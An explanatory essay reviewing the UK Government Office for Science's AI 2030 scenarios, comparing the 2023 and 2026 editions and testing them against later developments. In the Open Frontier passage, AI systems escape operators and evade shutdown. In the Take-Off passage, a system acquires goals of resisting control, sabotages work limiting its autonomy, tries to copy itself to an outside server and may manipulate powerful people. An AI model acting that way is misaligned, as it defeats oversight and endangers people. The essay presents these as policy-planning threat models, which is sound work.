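Staff wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that made little sense. Experts thought, for example, that close cooperation between countries fitted best with tightly controlled AI, because governments would find it easier to agree on rules for it. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. Staff scored each of the five from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and then wrote the stories. More than 70 experts contributed overall.

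Since the experts voted for variety and interest, a likely but dull future could easily have lost. The winners were:

- Unpredictable Advanced AI: open-source developers build highly autonomous agents, which some people use to discover vaccines and others to attack public services.
- AI Disrupts the Workforce: big technology firms sell narrow but capable systems that replace workers in fields such as accounting and road freight, and the public turns against them.
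- AI "Wild West": companies, hobbyists and authoritarian states all run moderately capable systems, and the police can't keep up with the fraud.
- Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge: very general AI spreads through the economy, and one system may be too general for anybody to test fully.
- AI Disappoints: progress is slow, investors lose interest and use is patchy.

None of these scenarios is benign, and GO-Science intended that. It wanted departments to test new policies against the scenarios, so it left out any new action by the UK government. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which meant that a benign scenario would have had to include the sort of policy it was supposed to test. GO-Science described AI's possible benefits separately, but when a research company showed the scenarios to members of the public, they found the risks much easier to imagine.

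### The first audience

GO-Science first tried the scenarios on permanent secretaries, the officials who run government departments, on 24 November 2023. McLean described the session to the Communications and Digital Committee four days later. When Lord Hall asked which scenario had pushed the group hardest, she warned him that the officials had worked in three separate groups, so "it was not a proper experiment; there were no replicates".

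McLean's least favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, in which AI is "just another damp squib". Nobody fixes the models' tendency to generate false information, and everyone goes back to spreadsheets and Google. Two of the other scenarios involve AI that nobody can reliably control or test, so McLean seems to have minded losing the benefits of AI more than facing those risks.

McLean thought the Wild West scenario was probably the most challenging. She said government would face a great many companies instead of four or five "that we can squash when they are bad". One official had said the market would sort it out, and another wanted very clever regulators who would design AIs to regulate the AIs. McLean did not have the scenarios with her, and her summary was loose. She said open models would win and become the best, but in the published version that happens in the Unpredictable Advanced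 AI scenario. The published Wild West scenario has a more crowded field, in which big companies still compete.

She hoped to use the scenarios across Whitehall over the following year. The report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science didn't publish it until April 2025. Parts were out of date by then, because the scenarios include "key turning points in 2025", such as a shortage of advanced chips, which only the biggest companies could afford, and that year was already under way. GO-Science had warned that it wrote the scenarios quickly for the summit and that parts might soon date.

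### The 2026 edition

GO-Science worked with AISI and DSIT on the second set of scenarios and published it on 15 June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) has six uncertainties, up from five in the first set. It scores labour displacement separately because reviewers had pointed out that how widely firms use AI and whether it replaces their workers are different questions. It also replaces "safety" with "security", which covers both whether AI does what its operators intend and how much harm people do with it.

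A score of 5 means more of something, which is bad news in the case of labour displacement. GO-Science's charts and annexes differ from the headings of its stories in places (one annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access), but the headings give these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
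| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome that GO-Science found plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI well ahead of what existed in June 2026.

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and takes over some junior jobs, but firms don't trust it with much else. In Open Frontier, downloadable "open-weight" models almost catch up with the best closed ones, which gives both start-ups and criminals cheap access to powerful AI. Open Frontier has the lowest capability score of the scenarios, but some of its AI systems have escaped their operators, gathered resources and evaded shutdown.

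### The same AI with different effects on jobs

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, and GO-Science describes the AI in almost the same words in each. The AI can do most of what a remote worker can do, including projects that would take the worker a month or more. Yet labour displacement scores 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy.

The difference comes from what employers do with the technology. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more with the staff they have. Wages rise in the jobs most exposed to AI, and those workers spend more on services such as hospitality and building work, which supports jobs there. The economy might grow by as much as a third over the 2030s.

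In Transformation Economy, AI of this standard arrives in 2029 and firms rush to adopt it. An AI worker costs much less than a human one, and firms that see rivals pulling ahead accept the legal risks of automation. Only half of the people they replace find new work, often at lower pay. Consumers then spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI should have brought. Two American companies supply the leading systems, so much of the profit leaves Britain.

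GO-Science mostly assumes this contrast rather than explaining it. It expects safer AI to displace more workers, other things being equal, because firms will let it work alone. But Augmented Growth has the safer AI and the lower displacement, so law, custom and scarce computing power must be restraining automation quite strongly. Computing power is also scarce in Transformation Economy, where displacement is higher. A minister who preferred Augmented Growth would want to know how strong these restraints had to be, and the scores don't show that.

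### Take-Off and existential harm

In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, and each advance speeds up the next. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every mental task. During training, the leading system acquires goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, and its developers don't notice. China is close behind the United States, so the Americans hurry the system into critical services and dismiss people who worry about it. The system quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. People still sign off the big decisions, though they mostly approve advice they can't understand.

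A department could use this story to test the first of Burnham's guardrails, because people in Take-Off have plenty of hints that the system is going wrong and still can't tell.

GO-Science places the worst harm after 2030, when such a system might disrupt infrastructure or manipulate powerful people to keep its position. "In the most extreme case", this could threaten human existence. One of the report's key findings is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Existential harm was not among the key findings of the 2023 scenarios, where GO-Science mentioned it mainly to report that many experts thought it very unlikely. The new finding is only that such harm "could" happen, which gives no better idea of the odds than the summit paper did. Because GO-Science left UK policy out of every scenario, it has not shown that intervention would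 prevent the harm.

### What changed between the editions

GO-Science set out the changes to the scenarios in an annex. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints, McLean's least favourite scenario, because AI was now "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Open Frontier developed from the Wild West and pays more attention to the benefits of open models. Transformation Economy revises AI Disrupts the Workforce by raising adoption from 3 to 5, since jobs can't disappear on that scale unless most firms use AI.

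Take-Off combines Knife's Edge with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI. Its safety score fell from 4 to 1, a sensible correction because nobody in the scenario could fully test the AI. GO-Science filled the free place with Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, and so dropped its earlier rule against largely favourable scenarios.

GO-Science moved the whole scoring scale up between editions, so scores from different editions are easy to misread. Open Frontier has a 1 for capability where the Wild West had a 3, but Open Frontier's AI is far more powerful. It can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, whereas criminals in the Wild West cloned voices and ran scams.

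### No odds and no policy

GO-Science says it gives no probabilities because nobody knows even the full range of outcomes, so any numbers would be falsely precise. Sometimes a department can decide without probabilities. For example, a plan to train many more programmers looks weak even in Slow Burn, where AI writes nearly all code. But a department that can afford to prepare for only one of two risks, such as mass unemployment and a wave of cyberattacks, needs some idea of which is more likely.

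The AI 2030 scenarios document still contains some forecasts. GO-Science expects a few companies to continue dominating frontier AI, which implies that the Open Frontier scenario is unlikely. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported this as something "the government expects", although GO-Science had marked the document as not a statement of policy.

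GO-Science also did not fully follow its rule about leaving out UK policy. Augmented Growth depends on safety standards agreed among allies, including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. Britain therefore appears to have helped set international rules for AI, even though the scenario assumes no new UK government policy. This is partly why Augmented Growth is the most attractive of the five scenarios.

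### The lowest capability score and the proofs of November 2026

At the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 helps with scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Five months after GO-Science published this description, AI was making breakthroughs in mathematics.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two similar-looking formulas for combining the numbers in a square grid. A computer can work out one of them, the determinant, with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that no such method exists for the other, the permanent. Both proofs have computer-checked versions, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove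 the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

One could object that the AI did not act autonomously, because people chose these problems and set the models to work. That objection applies less easily to another result from the same week. Three researchers published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, which had been an open problem for decades. According to Aaronson, they wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked and simplified the result.

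A better defence of GO-Science is that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts, and GO-Science did expect AI to beat experts in fields where checking is easy. But it lists mathematics among those fields only from capability 3 upwards, and it says that AI at capability 1 remains "limited at producing novel insights". In mathematics, at least, the AI described in Slow Burn and Open Frontier for 2030 is less capable than the AI of November 2026. Those scenarios may still be right about work that is hard to check, such as negotiation or setting strategy.

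The middle scenarios may also be too cautious. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. GO-Science reports that this rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months, but elsewhere in the same report it gives the doubling time as seven months. Even at that slower rate, models would manage a month's work (about 160 hours) by the spring of 2028, earlier than either middle scenario requires. GO-Science rightly warns that real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, so this calculation is a reason to doubt the scenarios' dates, not a forecast.

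A larger problem is that none of the five 2026 scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. Wherever capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4. GO-Science admits that the combination could occur if laws, habits or costs get in the way. The 2023 set included one such scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, with 5 for capability and 2 for use, but GO-Science dropped it. Yet by its own figures, only about one British firm in four was using AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees used it. After the autumn's proofs, slow adoption of very capable AI looks like one of the more useful futures to plan for.

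### The gap between open and closed models

In Transformation Economy, open-weight models in 2030 are about 18 months behind the best closed ones. When GO-Science wrote the scenario, it estimated that the gap was then about three months.

The gap was still about that size at the end of the year. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data and gave a lag of 4.4 months in September. These comparisons can only cover models that outsiders can test, so the lag behind models that companies keep to themselves could be longer.

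A scenario doesn't have to continue the current trend, and GO-Science explains the wider gap by saying that only two companies can still afford to train the leading models. But an 18-month lag would be a big change. Mozilla calculated that a lag of 4.4 months lets closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. At the same rate of progress, an 18-month lag would make that nearly ten times. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, so the gap was, if anything, closing. The size of the gap matters most for security planning, because criminals can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A department that tested its cyber defences only against Transformation Economy would be assuming that attackers with open models are much further behind than they are now.

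### Who has used them?

GO-Science says the 2023 scenarios are "in regular demand" and that departments have used them widely. In her foreword, McLean hopes the new ones will become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. Thirteen government bodies, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Justice, took part in the workshops for the 2026 edition, which shows that they knew about the scenarios but not that they planned with them. Global Government Forum summarised the report but quoted no critics and no department that had used it.

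The best evidence is a case study that two officials from the Department of Health and Social Care supplied for the report. Their department adapted the scenarios to health and care, asking, for instance, whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it, and what each future would mean for patients and staff. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the results were credible. The officials describe only their method and name no policy that changed as a result.

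They also assumed that AI would be highly capable, which GO-Science had declined to do, and kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. The proofs of November 2026 make that assumption look reasonable. But GO-Science gives all three scenarios a 4 or 5 for adoption, so they leave out a health service that is slow to use very capable AI, which is at least as easy to imagine.
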